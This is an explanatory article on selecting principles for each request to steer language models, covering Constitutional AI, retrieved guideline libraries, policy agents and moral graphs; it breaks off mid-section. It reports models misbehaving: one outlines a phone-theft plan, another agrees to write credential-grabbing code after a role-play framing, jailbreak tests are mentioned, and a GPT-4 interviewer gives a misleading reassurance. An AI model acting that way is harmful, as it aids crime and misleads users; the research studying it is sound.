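# Choosing principles for each request to guide a language model's answer

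## What it means to choose principles for each request

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies that offer these models as assistants want some control over how they answer, and one way to get it is to write down principles. A principle here is a sentence or short passage in plain language that describes how to give or judge an answer, such as "discourage illegal activity" or "admit when your information may be out of date". Most systems apply one list of principles to every request. A smaller group picks or writes principles for each request, so the model receives different instructions for a question about sunscreen than for a question about a loan.

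Four letters are enough to describe the procedure. Let *x* be the request, meaning what the user typed and whatever context comes with it. Let *L* be the principle library, a stored collection of principles. A component called the retriever takes *x*, scores the principles in *L* for relevance and returns a small set *K*. The model then writes the answer *y* from *x* and *K* together:

*K* = retrieve(*x*, *L*)

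*y* = answer(*x*, *K*)

The members of *K* are situated principles, meaning principles chosen or written for one particular request. In an example from *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for sunscreen advice, and in that user's culture the question also raises expectations about clothing. When *K* includes a norm about those expectations, the unaltered model adds clothing recommendations to its advice.

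The usual alternative is a fixed system prompt, a set of instructions that an operator puts in front of every conversation. Here *K* never varies and no retriever is needed. Anthropic publishes the core of the system prompts for its Claude models, and Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared two successive versions. The newer one forbids Claude to reproduce song lyrics and to give dosing protocols for illegal drugs. Claude receives both instructions even when a user only wants help with a spreadsheet. This prompt may not be entirely fixed, since Claude told Willison that it also contains blocks of text that depend on which features a session has switched on. Those blocks would still depend on the features and not on what the user asks.

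The technique for choosing principles for each request comes from work on retrieving facts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis and Perez (2020) connected a language model to an external store of text that it could search while writing. They found that its output was more specific and more factual than that of a comparable model without the store. Any system that looks up passages and adds them to the prompt is now commonly called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In *IREA*, Han, Yeom and Kim (2026) use the term "normative RAG" for a system that looks up norms instead of facts.

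Most retrievers work with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and the program that computes it has learned to give texts of similar meaning similar lists. Think of each list as an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions. If **v** is the arrow for the request and **w** the arrow for a principle, the standard score is the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(*x*, *p*) = (**v** · **w**) / (‖**v**‖ ‖**w**‖)

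The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. The retriever computes it for every principle *p* in *L* and keeps the few with the highest scores.

A high similarity score means that two texts resemble each other, but one may still not apply to the other. *Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) gives the example of a Wikipedia sentence that describes Hamas as a "militant organization". A similarity search of Wikipedia's neutrality policy returned advice on describing political movements. The sentence actually broke the rule against stating disputed characterisations in Wikipedia's own voice, and that rule shares almost no words with the sentence.

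### Random principles and a stolen phone

The idea of picking principles case by case grew out of a training method. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to make an assistant less harmful without paying people to label harmful answers. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles for the model's behaviour as a whole, and had the model use it to correct its own answers. In their example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model, trained so far only to be helpful, recommends an app. The researchers then ask it to identify ways in which the reply is harmful, unethical or illegal, and it writes that the plan invades the neighbour's privacy and may break the law. They ask for a rewrite, and the new reply advises against getting into the wifi. This process of criticism and revision is called the critique step. Bai and colleagues ran it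 four times on each of some 183,000 prompts and trained a new model on the revised answers.

Users of the finished model never saw any of this. Researchers later ran the critique step while the model was answering a request. In *Reflect* (2026), the model scores its own draft against a set of principles, explains where the draft scored badly and rewrites it before the user sees an answer.

The 2022 constitution held sixteen principles for the critique step, and the program drew one at random each time. The draw did not depend on the request *x*. Bai and colleagues drew at random because varied revisions give the later stages of training more to explore. Harmlessness scores hardly changed when they used more or fewer principles, perhaps because many of the sixteen were similar. But they called their own selection of principles ad hoc, and said in a footnote that future principles should come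 from a larger set of stakeholders and vary with the use and place of deployment.

*Contextual Constitutional AI*, a four-week course project by Naik from 2024, shows how a random draw can go badly wrong on a single example. Asked how to steal an iPhone from an Apple store, Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, condemned theft and then gave a four-step plan: study the cameras, create a distraction, hide the phone, and leave quickly. Naik then applied one of the sixteen principles that the draw could easily have selected, which asks for the strongest argument that something in the answer is misogynistic. The model found no direct evidence of misogyny but suggested that "distraction" might imply using a woman as the lure. Its revision called for a visible disturbance instead and kept the rest of the plan. The revision follows the principle well, but it is still a guide to stealing a phone,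 and the 2022 procedure would have added it to the training data.

Naik did not count how often this would happen, but did tabulate what each of the sixteen principles covers, and six of them mention illegality. Four independent draws miss all six with probability (10/16)⁴, or about 15 percent. The real rate of complete misses must be lower, because some of the other ten principles cover harm in general and would probably apply to a theft. But Bai and colleagues trained on the revisions from every step, so an early miss left a flawed revision in the training data even if a later draw corrected the problem. Naik's remedy, contextual constitutional AI, weighted the draw by the faults in the draft.

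In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) had by then tried letting the model choose. Their system, Self-Align, put sixteen general rules into the prompt, followed by five worked examples in which the assistant first writes "internal thoughts" that name the rules that apply. In one example, the user asks who is president of the United States in 2025. The assistant writes that its knowledge ends in 2021, cites the rules on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge, and then answers. In the notation above, all of *L* goes into the prompt and the model picks *K*.

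The rules and examples together took up more than 1,700 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), and the method works only while every rule fits into what the model can read at once. Sun, Shen and colleagues avoided this limit by training a model on the answers and then dropping the rules from the prompt. Current models can read far longer prompts than the 2023 LLaMA model the researchers used, so sixteen rules would no longer be a burden, though several thousand still would be.

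### What a builder has to decide

Anyone who wants *K* to depend on *x* faces four choices:

1. Where the principles come from. Researchers can write them, as Bai and colleagues did, or a model can draft guidelines in advance, as in Guide-Align. They can also come from the public. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) has a model split people's free-form wishes for AI into single principles, and moral graphs organise values drawn from interviews.
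2. How to match them to the request. The retriever may compare embeddings, or a model may judge for each principle whether its condition holds.
3. Where to insert them. They can enter the prompt before the model writes anything, steer the choice of words during writing, or serve as the standard in a critique step afterwards.
4. How to measure success. A builder can check whether the retriever found the right principles, whether the answer followed them, or whether people like the answer better.

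Nearly all published figures depend on how researchers handled the last of these. Open-ended answers have no answer key and human raters are slow, so most researchers use a model judge, a language model that scores or compares answers. Zhang and colleagues checked theirs against two human annotators on 200 answers produced by four methods. The judge and the humans ranked the methods in the same order, but they differed on the share of answers that reflected at least one correct norm. The gap between the two best methods on this measure was ten points in the judge's ratings and only two in the humans'. A judge of this quality can be used to find which method is ahead, but one should be wary of quoting the size of the gap.

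Researchers also commonly test a model by giving it oracle principles directly, meaning the principles known to be right for the test item. The result shows how well the model would do with a perfect retriever, so it separates failures to select the right principles from failures to follow them.

The first choice divides the field into two main routes, retrieving and generating. On the retrieving route, the library *L* exists before the request arrives. The generating route doesn't need a library, because a model writes the principles *K* from the request *x*. *SPRI* (Zhan, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) takes the generating route. So do Zhang and colleagues, who trained one model to write cultural norms and passed them to a second model that they left unchanged.

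Zhang and colleagues also tried retrieving norms from a library, with poor results. On SafeWorld, a set of questions in which cultural norms matter, 52 percent of answers reflected a correct norm when the model had no help. Retrieved norms lowered that to between 49 and 51 percent, while generated norms raised it to 77 percent. On a second set, CultureBank, retrieval cut the figure from 81 percent to 50 or less, and generated norms left it unchanged. The library consisted of the norms used to train the generator, originally 610, and nobody had assembled it to cover the topics in the two tests, so the experiment is better evidence about searching a library that lacks the right entry than about retrieval in general.

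The routes differ in whether people can review a principle before a model uses it, and no score captures this difference. People can read, debate and approve a stored principle in advance, but a generated principle is written when the request arrives, and the model acts on it before anyone has read it.

### The case for and the case against

The main argument for situated principles is that they are more precise. Zhan and colleagues point out that what counts as harmful or unethical depends on the situation, so a model told only to avoid harm must still work out most of what that means for the request. There is also some evidence that a few well-chosen principles work better than the full set. Sun, Xu and Li had a model rewrite 107 Wikipedia sentences that editors had flagged as biased. It repaired 68.2 percent of them with an average of 21 applicable rules in the prompt and 63.5 percent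 with all of the roughly 130 rules, a difference of five sentences. On a test of programming style, the same comparison gave scores of 9.36 and 9.32 on a ten-point scale, a negligible difference.

Advocates also argue that a library of principles is easy to update. Han and colleagues warn that retraining a model each time norms change may damage its general abilities, whereas editing a library takes minutes. This is a good argument against training norms into the model, but a weak one against a fixed system prompt, which is just as easy to edit. For example, Willison noticed that the ban on song lyrics appeared within days of news that music publishers were suing Anthropic. A library's advantage over a prompt is that it can grow without making every request longer.

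Choosing principles for each request matters most where norms differ from place to place. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a tutor for young children with a medical assistant, whose principles differ because the institutions and public norms around them differ. *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of variation: people may interpret a value differently, pursue it by different means, or rank it differently against other values. For example, two groups can disagree over whether a sentence blaming immigrants for every problem is hate speech or political opinion, and two others can agree that it is hateful but disagree over whether free speech should protect it. Anyone writing one list of principles for everybody has to take a side in both disputes or word the list so vaguely that the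 choice is left to the model.

However, a system that selects rules can choose the wrong ones, while showing the model every rule ensures that the relevant one is included. In the Wikipedia test, ordinary retrieval by similarity repaired at best 60.8 percent of the sentences, fewer than showing all the rules did. Norms are also harder to find than facts. A question about an event usually shares names with the document that answers it, while a story about a friend's behaviour may share no words with the rule of thumb it illustrates. When Han and colleagues ran a plain embedding search over two collections of such stories, it ranked the right rule first about 21 percent of the time in each.

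Better selection costs more money because it takes more model calls. Sun, Xu and Li's method asks a model a separate question for every rule in the library, so it makes over a hundred calls before the answer begins. SPRI has a second model criticise the principles for up to four rounds and then the answer for up to four more.

Selection also makes a system less predictable. Anyone can read and test a fixed prompt, and Willison could compare two versions line by line. When a retriever chooses the principles, two requests that differ by a phrase may get different ones, so testers have to examine the retriever as well as the model. Logging *K* for every answer helps people explain failures afterwards but does little to help them predict failures.

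A more radical objection is that capable models may not need the help. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* reported in 2023 that the largest models of the time learned harmless behaviour from a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". In January 2026 Anthropic replaced Claude's list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them, because it believed that specific rules, though predictable and testable, work poorly in situations they did not anticipate. The company also found in 2026 that its newest models needed fewer instructions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*. These findings are a reason to avoid piling up general advice, but a much weaker reason to withhold local knowledge, since a model cannot work out a particular hospital's policy on visitors from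 good judgment alone.

No method of selection settles whose principles are right. Sun, Shen and colleagues did not regard their sixteen rules, or any other single set, as globally appropriate. Arzberger and colleagues give the example of fairness, which can mean doing the most for the worst-off or treating like cases alike. A good retriever can match a request about fairness to both principles, but it has no means of choosing between them. If the library *L* holds only one, whoever filled it has already made the choice. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes keeping commitments to human rights and democratic values relatively fixed while letting the public revise contextual norms over time. It leaves open which changes count as ordinary revision and which are fundamental enough to need a higher threshold.

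## Building a library and finding the right principles in it

Many organisations that want a principle library already have the text for one. A model can split an airline's refund policy or Wikipedia's neutrality policy, for example, into separate entries. In *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), a model parses a policy into a tree of topics and instructions and stores each instruction with the sentence it came from. A second pass collects the document's own examples of following or breaking the instruction, and the prompt prohibits invented ones. A model can easily add an obligation that the policy doesn't contain, and a reviewer can check for this by comparing each entry with its stored sentence. Sun, Xu and Li turned Wikipedia's neutrality policy into 119 rules and had a program discard any rule whose source sentence it could not find in the policy. When they left out their final round of checks,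 the share of biased sentences that their model repaired fell from 68.2 to 64.5 percent.

If there is no document to draw principles from, a model can write the library. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2024) built Guide-Align this way in *Ensuring Safe and High-Quality Outputs*. They collected 153,413 requests, of which about a third were ordinary instructions and the rest were meant to provoke unsafe answers. For each request, they asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model with safety training, whether the text was unsafe or might lead an assistant to answer unsafely. If GPT-3.5 answered yes, they asked it for guidelines on responding safely. Otherwise, they asked it for guidelines on responding well.

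One of these requests came from a user who had lost a job, a home and a partner and wanted to turn their life around by committing a crime. GPT-3.5 wrote guidelines telling the assistant to discourage crime, suggest constructive steps such as seeking professional help, withhold information that would support a crime, and point to useful resources. It wrote roughly five guidelines per request, 767,207 in all.

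Asking GPT-3.5 about safety before it wrote guidelines changed what it wrote. One request looked innocent but led the assistant to compile a list of terms to avoid. After the safety question, GPT-3.5 added a guideline to watch for misuse, because someone could use such a list for racial abuse, a risk it missed without the question. A library of this kind can only cover the risks that the model writing it identifies, and Luo and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 over the stronger GPT-4 to save money.

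A third source of principles is a system's own mistakes. *RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used them to produce rules for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. A model was given records of a failed attempt and a correct one, and asked for an if–then rule that would have prevented the failure. The rule was kept only if adding it to the prompt improved the result on the same task. This test rejects advice that sounds sensible but doesn't improve the result. It is hard to use for questions of value, where there is usually no correct attempt to compare with.

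The builder must also decide how detailed the entries should be. Luo and colleagues compared broad and narrow guidelines on a request from a user who wanted to steal trade secrets to pay for research into "neuroweaponry". With three broad guidelines, the model refused and offered help within the law. With four narrow ones, it also refused, but discussed legitimate funding and other research the user could pursue. Both answers were safe, and the narrow guidelines mainly made the answer more useful.

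But narrow principles each fit fewer requests, so a library needs more of them and the retriever has more chances to pick a bad one. A badly chosen principle can be worse than none. In another of their examples, a user tells the model that it is a hired programmer and asks for code to get the account details on a computer. The model refused when it had no guidelines, but after receiving three guidelines, to be engaging, to attempt tasks a computer can do and to write code, it agreed and asked which programming language the user preferred.

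### Conditions and exceptions

A principle is hard to retrieve for the right request if it doesn't specify when it applies. Sun, Xu and Li therefore stored every rule as a condition and an action, and had a model rewrite any vague ones. Their instructions give "The text is biased" as an example of a weak condition, because deciding whether it holds is most of the task. A better condition is that the sentence states an evaluation without attributing it to anyone, which a reader can check by looking at the sentence. The action also becomes more specific, changing from making the text neutral to replacing the evaluation with a neutral term or naming who holds it.

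This rewriting mattered most of the five steps in their procedure. Without it, the model that selects rules matched 28 to each Wikipedia sentence instead of 22, and the share of sentences repaired fell from 68.2 to 63.6 percent. On problems about whether basketball transactions comply with the NBA's collective agreement, skipping the rewriting raised the number of matched rules from 14 to 34 and lowered accuracy from 35.9 to 29.2 percent. The tests were small, so these drops amount to five sentences and about ten basketball problems, but results worsened on two very different documents.

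Vague principles also lead different models to different verdicts. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five models whether real conversations complied with each of 56 principles from an earlier constitution for Claude. For 20 of the principles, the models were not unanimous on more than half of the conversations. On the principle that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they disagreed on more than 85 percent.

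He and colleagues then tried to reduce the disagreement by changing the wording. They had one model judge each conversation twelve times, each time under a different way of reading rules that they borrowed from law, such as reading narrowly or reading for the general purpose. If *P*(*y*) is the share of readings that reach verdict *y*, the disagreement is the entropy

*D* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*)

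which is 0 when all twelve readings agree and 1 when they split evenly between yes and no. A second model proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for those that lowered the average *D*. One rule originally required every response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, and scored 0.265. The new version says that a response must not promote or condone them, and scores 0.027.

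The new rule is clearer but less demanding. A soup recipe satisfies a rule against condoning torture, but not one that requires opposing it, and much of the original disagreement probably came from conversations unrelated to torture. Retrieving the old rule only when a user brings up torture would remove most of those cases while keeping the stronger requirement. Most of the seven people who checked the chosen rewordings saw no substantial change of meaning, but He and colleagues still warn that a more consistent rule may depart from what its writer intended.

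Exceptions are another way to make a principle precise. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had a model propose principles to explain which answer had been preferred in each of a set of pairs. Their method, ICAI+, tests each principle on a sample of pairs and drops the poor ones. If a principle does moderately well, the model improves it using cases where the principle succeeded and cases where it failed. Many of the new versions contain "unless" or "except". One is to prefer answers with concrete details about features, except when the user wants something brief.

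A model judge that followed the refined list correctly predicted 65.5 percent of new choices, against 64.5 percent with the unrefined list, a difference well within the margin of error. When the researchers instead took a majority vote of the principles, refining the list raised accuracy from 60.7 to 64.6 percent. Refinement probably helped the vote more because a model judge can already supply missing exceptions from its own judgment. But the extra clauses made the principles harder to apply. Pairs of different models agreed on whether a principle applied in 80.9 percent of cases, down from 82.8 percent, and most of the drop came from the weakest model in the group. A builder who relies on a small model for matching may do better with two short principles than with one long one full of exceptions.

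### Removing duplicates and keeping the library current

A library written one request at a time soon fills with near copies. If the retriever returns six versions of "discourage crime", the model has in effect received one principle. Luo and colleagues cut their 767,207 guidelines to about 33,000 with fuzzy string matching, which compares the letters of two texts rather than their meaning. They removed only close copies at this stage, to preserve fine distinctions, and ran a stricter check after retrieval. For each new request, the system fetches 20 guidelines, drops any that are too similar to others and keeps the top six.

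String matching misses duplicate principles that are worded differently. Sun, Xu and Li instead had a model compare the meanings of principles, limiting comparisons to those that shared a topic tag to save calls. The model merged duplicates and flagged conflicts. Without this step, the system repaired three fewer sentences on the Wikipedia test. The loss was larger on the basketball problems, at 4.6 percentage points, probably because the NBA agreement repeats similar provisions for several kinds of contract exception.

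Gao and colleagues asked a harder question, namely whether each rule was worth its length. They gave a library *H* the cost

cost(*H*) = α Σ ℓ(*r*) − [*k* ln *p* + (*n* − *k*) ln(1 − *p*)], where *p* = *k*/*n*

Here ℓ(*r*) is the length of rule *r*, *n* is the number of recorded failures, *k* is the number the library corrects, and α sets how heavily length counts. The program tries deleting each rule or making it more general, and keeps a change if it lowers the total. Suppose a library corrects 80 of 100 failures, and would correct 79 with one rule deleted. The second term would rise from 50.0 to 51.4, so the program deletes the rule only if the length term falls by more than 1.4.

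The second part of this formula is lowest when the library corrects every failure or none, so a library that corrects fewer than half could get a better (lower) score by correcting even fewer. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from a set of rules that already performs well. On one test of tool use, the procedure cut 151 rules to 121 and accuracy rose from 54.8 to 56.6 percent. On another, it cut 72 rules to 67 and accuracy rose from 27.6 to 31.1 percent. The first gain is little larger than the variation between runs, but the result at least suggests that a builder can remove rules without losing accuracy.

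Policies also need updating, often because their writers left something out. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline whose policy offers compensation to customers who complain about a delay and want to change or cancel their booking. Read literally, the policy gives nothing to customers who complain but keep their booking, although the airline meant to compensate them too. In PolicyBank, a developer tests the agent before release and comments on its mistakes. A second model reads the conversation and the comment, then adds an entry to the library, revises one or makes no change.

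The first revision can be wrong. The airline's policy said that travel insurance paid a full refund for cancellations due to health or weather. After one correction, the model extended the refund to other reasons, and the agent soon refunded an ineligible customer who had cancelled by choice. Another correction led the model to distinguish unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones.

Choi and colleagues measured the effect on 21 airline tasks built around such gaps. The agent, running on Gemini 3 Pro, completed 1 percent of them with the written policy alone and 74 percent with PolicyBank. With clarifications written by a person, it completed 90 percent. The conditions were favourable because each task came right after another that had exposed the same gap, and the developer's comment described what the agent should have done. When the developer reported only success or failure, the agent completed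 31 percent. PolicyBank is therefore better at turning a correction into a usable entry than at finding out what went wrong. It would also turn a mistaken comment into policy, so someone should approve revisions before they take effect.

### Guide-Align's trained retriever

Searching a library with ordinary embeddings takes little compute, but it tends to miss the conditions that a good principle contains. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) gives the example of a search for "purple flower" that returned captions about purple butterflies. In *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026), a mismatch in meaning limited embedding search, keyword search and a mixture of the two on a library of 1,000 rules. Sun, Xu and Li compared two ways of searching the same set of rules. A mid-sized open model repaired 54.2 percent of the Wikipedia sentences when embeddings picked the rules, and 64.5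 percent when a model judged whether each rule applied.

A builder can reduce the mismatch by training the retriever on examples of good matches. Guide-Align already has such examples, because GPT-3.5 wrote each guideline for a particular request. Luo and colleagues used 624,672 of these pairs to train BERT, a small, fast language model. A retriever trained this way can learn that a question about a stolen password belongs with a guideline on privacy, even if the two share no words. Having GPT-3.5 write new guidelines for each request took about 26 times as long as using the retriever.

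The main safety test used 939 requests that a responsible model should decline. Luo and colleagues had three models answer them with and without retrieved guidelines, and a trained classifier marked each answer as harmful or harmless. Vicuna, the weakest of the three, is an open model that had no extra safety training. The last column shows the percentages as approximate counts.

| Model | Harmless without guidelines | Harmless with guidelines | Harmful answers, without → with |
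|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (13 billion parameters) | 94.4% | 97.9% | 53 → 20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.5% | 99.0% | 14 → 9 |
| GPT-4 | 97.6% | 99.7% | 23 → 3 |

All three models improved, including GPT-4, which was stronger than the model that wrote the guidelines. All three have long been superseded, and even in 2024 the test left them little room to improve. The gains varied by type of risk. A substantial share of Vicuna's harmful answers were to requests for private or sensitive information, and guidelines made such answers much less common. All the models did better on requests about malicious use and discrimination. The effect on misinformation was unclear, perhaps because a guideline to be accurate can't supply the facts.

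Luo and colleagues also tested whether guidelines improved answers in general. They used 103 questions about helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other matters, and GPT-4 compared each model's answers with and without guidelines twice, reversing their order the second time. Vicuna with guidelines won 104 comparisons, lost 80 and tied 22. GPT-3.5 with guidelines won 106, lost 60 and tied 40. Guidelines made Vicuna more helpful (23 wins to 12 losses) but barely changed its honesty (18 to 19). For GPT-3.5, they improved honesty (26 to 12) and slightly reduced helpfulness (19 to 23). Some of these differences may be chance because the categories are small, but a library that helps one model may not help another in the same way.

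GPT-4 compared Guide-Align's answers to 1,000 questions with those of Self-Align, the 2023 system that put sixteen general rules into every prompt, and preferred Guide-Align's by 24.8 percentage points. Vicuna wrote the Guide-Align answers, while the Self-Align answers came from a dataset that the Self-Align team had released. Luo and colleagues read the result as evidence for retrieved guidelines over general rules, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the margin is due to retrieval, because the answers came from different models as well as different principles.

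Luo and colleagues also tested the retriever separately, and it placed a safety guideline among its top three results for 94.7 percent of the 939 unsafe requests. Vicuna recognised only 39.0 percent of the same requests as harmful when asked directly, and 42.4 percent after seeing five examples. They conclude that the retriever makes GPT-3.5's ability to recognise risks available to models that lack it.

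The 94.7 percent is less impressive than it looks because every request in the test was unsafe. A retriever that returned safety guidelines for every request, even harmless ones, would have scored 100 percent. GPT-3.5 had also written 64 percent of the original guidelines for requests meant to provoke unsafe answers, so three guidelines drawn at random from that pool would include at least one of these about 95 percent of the time. This baseline is rough, because removing duplicates may have changed the mix and some of those guidelines may not be about safety. A convincing test would include harmless requests and check whether the retriever found the right safety guideline rather than just any safety guideline.

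### Matching by label

Labels are easier to inspect than embeddings, because anyone can see why a principle came up. Contextual constitutional AI, the small training experiment with the stolen phone, gave the sixteen principles of the 2022 constitution thirteen labels, such as "harmful", "illegal" and "sexist". For every draft answer, the model that had written it named up to three labels that described its faults. For the phone answer it named "harmful", "unethical" and "illegal". A program then gave each principle *p* the odds

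odds(*p*) = *s* × ln(13/*m*) × max ln(16/*n*ₐ)

where *s* is the number of labels that the principle shares with the draft, *m* is the number of labels it carries in all, and *n*ₐ is the number of principles that carry label *a*. The maximum runs over the shared labels. The second factor favours principles about few things, and the third favours rare labels. The program divides the odds by their sum to get probabilities and draws one principle for the critique step.

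Principle 3 has the labels "harmful", "unethical" and "socially-biased". It shares the first two with the draft, so the first factor is 2. Since it has three labels, the second factor is ln(13/3) = 1.466. Eight principles have the label "harmful" and five have "unethical", so the rarer label gives a third factor of ln(16/5) = 1.163. The odds are 2 × 1.466 × 1.163 = 3.41. A principle labelled only "sexist" shares no labels with the draft and gets 0, so the program can no longer use it to check a plan to steal a phone for misogyny.

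The formula does not always give the best match the highest score, though. A principle with seven labels, including all three in the model's output, would get 3 × 0.619 × 1.163 = 2.16. The penalty for breadth outweighs the extra match, so this principle would score lower than principle 3, which isn't about illegality.

The results were disappointing. GPT-4o scored the models' helpfulness out of ten on 80 general questions. The model trained with matched principles averaged 5.81, compared with 6.01 for a model trained with random principles and 6.62 for the original model. All the trained models handled ten harmful requests well when these were asked directly. When each request followed a jailbreak prompt, which is text meant to make a model ignore its restrictions, the model trained with matched principles avoided harm on four of the ten and the one trained with random principles avoided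 it on all ten.

The contextual version may have done worse because it had less training data, not because its principles were better matched. The model identified no fault in about 60 percent of the drafts, and the contextual version discarded all of these, leaving about 1,200 of 3,000 examples in each stage of training. A mixed version kept them and drew their principles at random. It scored 6.15 for helpfulness and resisted the jailbreak on all ten requests. A fair test of matching would have trained the random version on the same 1,200 examples, though ten requests graded by hand are too few to settle much. The experiment does expose a weakness of labels, since an unsafe model may be bad at identifying its own faults, as Vicuna was at identifying harmful requests.

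Gao and colleagues use a more elaborate form of labelling for their tool rules. A model translates every rule and request into the same fixed fields, including topic, context and tool type, each with a limited vocabulary. The retriever first removes rules for tools the agent doesn't have, then compares the remaining fields by embedding. Errors in this comparison are less likely because the translation has already removed most differences in wording.

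### Letting a model choose

A capable model can also do the matching itself, but the results depend on the question it is given. Sun, Xu and Li normally asked whether the text satisfied a rule's condition. When they asked instead whether the rule was relevant, the share of Wikipedia sentences repaired fell to 63.6 percent, no better than when they showed the model every rule. Many rules are loosely relevant to a biased sentence, so the model selected 34 on average when asked about relevance, compared with 22 when asked about conditions.

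In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a model searches in the opposite direction, from a company's policy to the paragraphs of a contract that might break it. GPT-4.1 chose better paragraphs than embeddings did in nearly all settings, and choosing more than three brought little further benefit. However, the model that read the chosen paragraphs still reported far too many violations, so its overall score stayed around 40 out of 100.

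Asking about every principle separately takes a lot of computation when the library is large. PolicyBank instead gives the agent a retrieval tool that lists short headings, such as "cancelling with insurance". The agent chooses the headings it needs and receives the full entries, which state when a policy applies, what to verify, who is eligible and what to do. If a customer who asked about baggage then decides to cancel, the agent can check the list again, whereas a system that retrieves only once at the start would still be using the baggage policy. Choi and colleagues found that this method did only marginally worse than putting every entry into the prompt, but they caution that a weaker model may fail to call the tool.

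A library of 33,000 guidelines is too large for a model to sensibly read in full. A lightweight retriever can instead pick a shortlist, and a model can then judge which entries apply. The model can reject bad suggestions but can't recover a principle that the retriever left out, so the shortlist should err on the side of including too many.

Some policies are procedures, where the right instruction depends on what the agent has already done. For these, *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turns the whole policy into a graph of steps. After each customer message, a second model locates every open request in the graph and gives the agent its next step, such as confirming the customer's identity before changing a booking. The method was tested with GPT-5.4 on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and a task counted as solved only if the agent succeeded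 in all four attempts. The average success rate rose from 42 to 62 percent. Most of the gain came from the telephone company, whose policy consists largely of step-by-step procedures. Its success rate rose from 19 to 61 percent.

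## Using values gathered from people: moral graphs and group norms

A library of principles can also draw on the public, but asking people for their values rarely produces usable principles. Many reply with a single word such as "honesty" or with a political slogan, which gives a model little guidance on how to answer. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) proposed interviewing people about what they pay attention to when they make a choice, then asking others which of those values are wiser. Their method, developed at the Meaning Alignment Institute, produces a moral graph.

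Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a criterion that someone uses in choosing and cares about for its own sake. A person picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want it to be open and to suit an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion is a value. A values card has a title, a one-line summary and a short list of things to attend to. The card "Igniting Curiosity" lists signs of genuine curiosity in the user and moments when the user's eyes light up. A chatbot can't see the user's eyes, and they acknowledge that the best values for a person may not suit a language model.

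### From interviews to links

GPT-4 conducted the interviews. One participant, asked how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl considering an abortion, first wrote that the abortion would be murder. GPT-4 then asked about a decision that faith had guided. The participant described a pregnancy scare in college, the fear it caused, and a later habit of turning to the Bible. GPT-4 used this answer to write a card called "Religious Adherence", with the instruction that ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs.

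The participant objected that this would mean encouraging Muslims and Buddhists in a false religion. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide conversations with all users, then accepted the card without adding the restriction. That reassurance was misleading, because a moral graph is meant to guide a model's behaviour towards everyone.

Many participants describe the same value in different words. A program therefore looks for earlier cards with similar embeddings, and a model decides whether two cards would direct attention to the same things. If so, the participant sees the earlier card and says how well it fits. In a later check, 95 percent felt the merged card represented them well.

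GPT-4 then looks for pairs of cards in which one might improve on the other, and writes a story about someone who moves from the first card to the better one. In one story, the person starts with "Inspiring Discipline" and comes to see that discipline was a way to foster a sense of achievement, and that curiosity can foster it more powerfully. Participants read three such stories and answer yes, no or not sure when asked whether the person became wiser. If a majority say yes, the graph gains a link that records the context, the less wise card and the wiser one.

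In a moral graph, one value is wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, either because it clarifies what mattered in the other value or because it balances that value with other concerns. Someone who moved from igniting curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment would have turned to a different concern, so the graph shouldn't link those two cards.

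### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited a sample of 500 people that matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each person discussed one of three questions: the one about abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old won't do homework, and one about what weapons the January 6 rioters used. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97 percent arrived at a values card. The finished graph had 85 cards and 100 links.

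About 89 percent of participants felt well represented by the process. The same share thought their own card's position was fair when they saw it beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise. Three quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants. The researchers also ran two comparison studies, with 300 people each, on pol.is, a platform where people vote on one another's statements. The moral graph scored higher on every question about legitimacy. Participants never saw a model act on the graph, so all these ratings concern only the process and the graph itself.

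The graph contained one small cycle, a chain of links that leads back to the card where it began. A graph with only 100 links has little room for cycles, so finding just one is limited evidence that people broadly agree about wisdom. By a rough calculation, 100 links placed at random among 85 cards would form one or two cycles of up to four cards, or about five if no link crossed between the three questions. The trial's graph had fewer, but this may be partly because GPT-4 proposed the pairs and wrote stories that made each move sound plausible.

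Klingefjord and colleagues accept that a convincing story might sway people. Researchers could measure this by giving some participants a story that runs in the opposite direction. There were also few judgments per link. The 500 participants read three stories each, which makes 1,500 judgments, or at most 15 per link on average.

They also examined whether values held by people with relevant experience rank higher. Among participants who had had or considered an abortion, the most common card was "Informed Autonomy". As more judgments came in, this card rose in the ranking that uses chains of links but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one card on one question.

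### From a request to a prompt

Klingefjord and colleagues also showed how a model could use the graph while answering:

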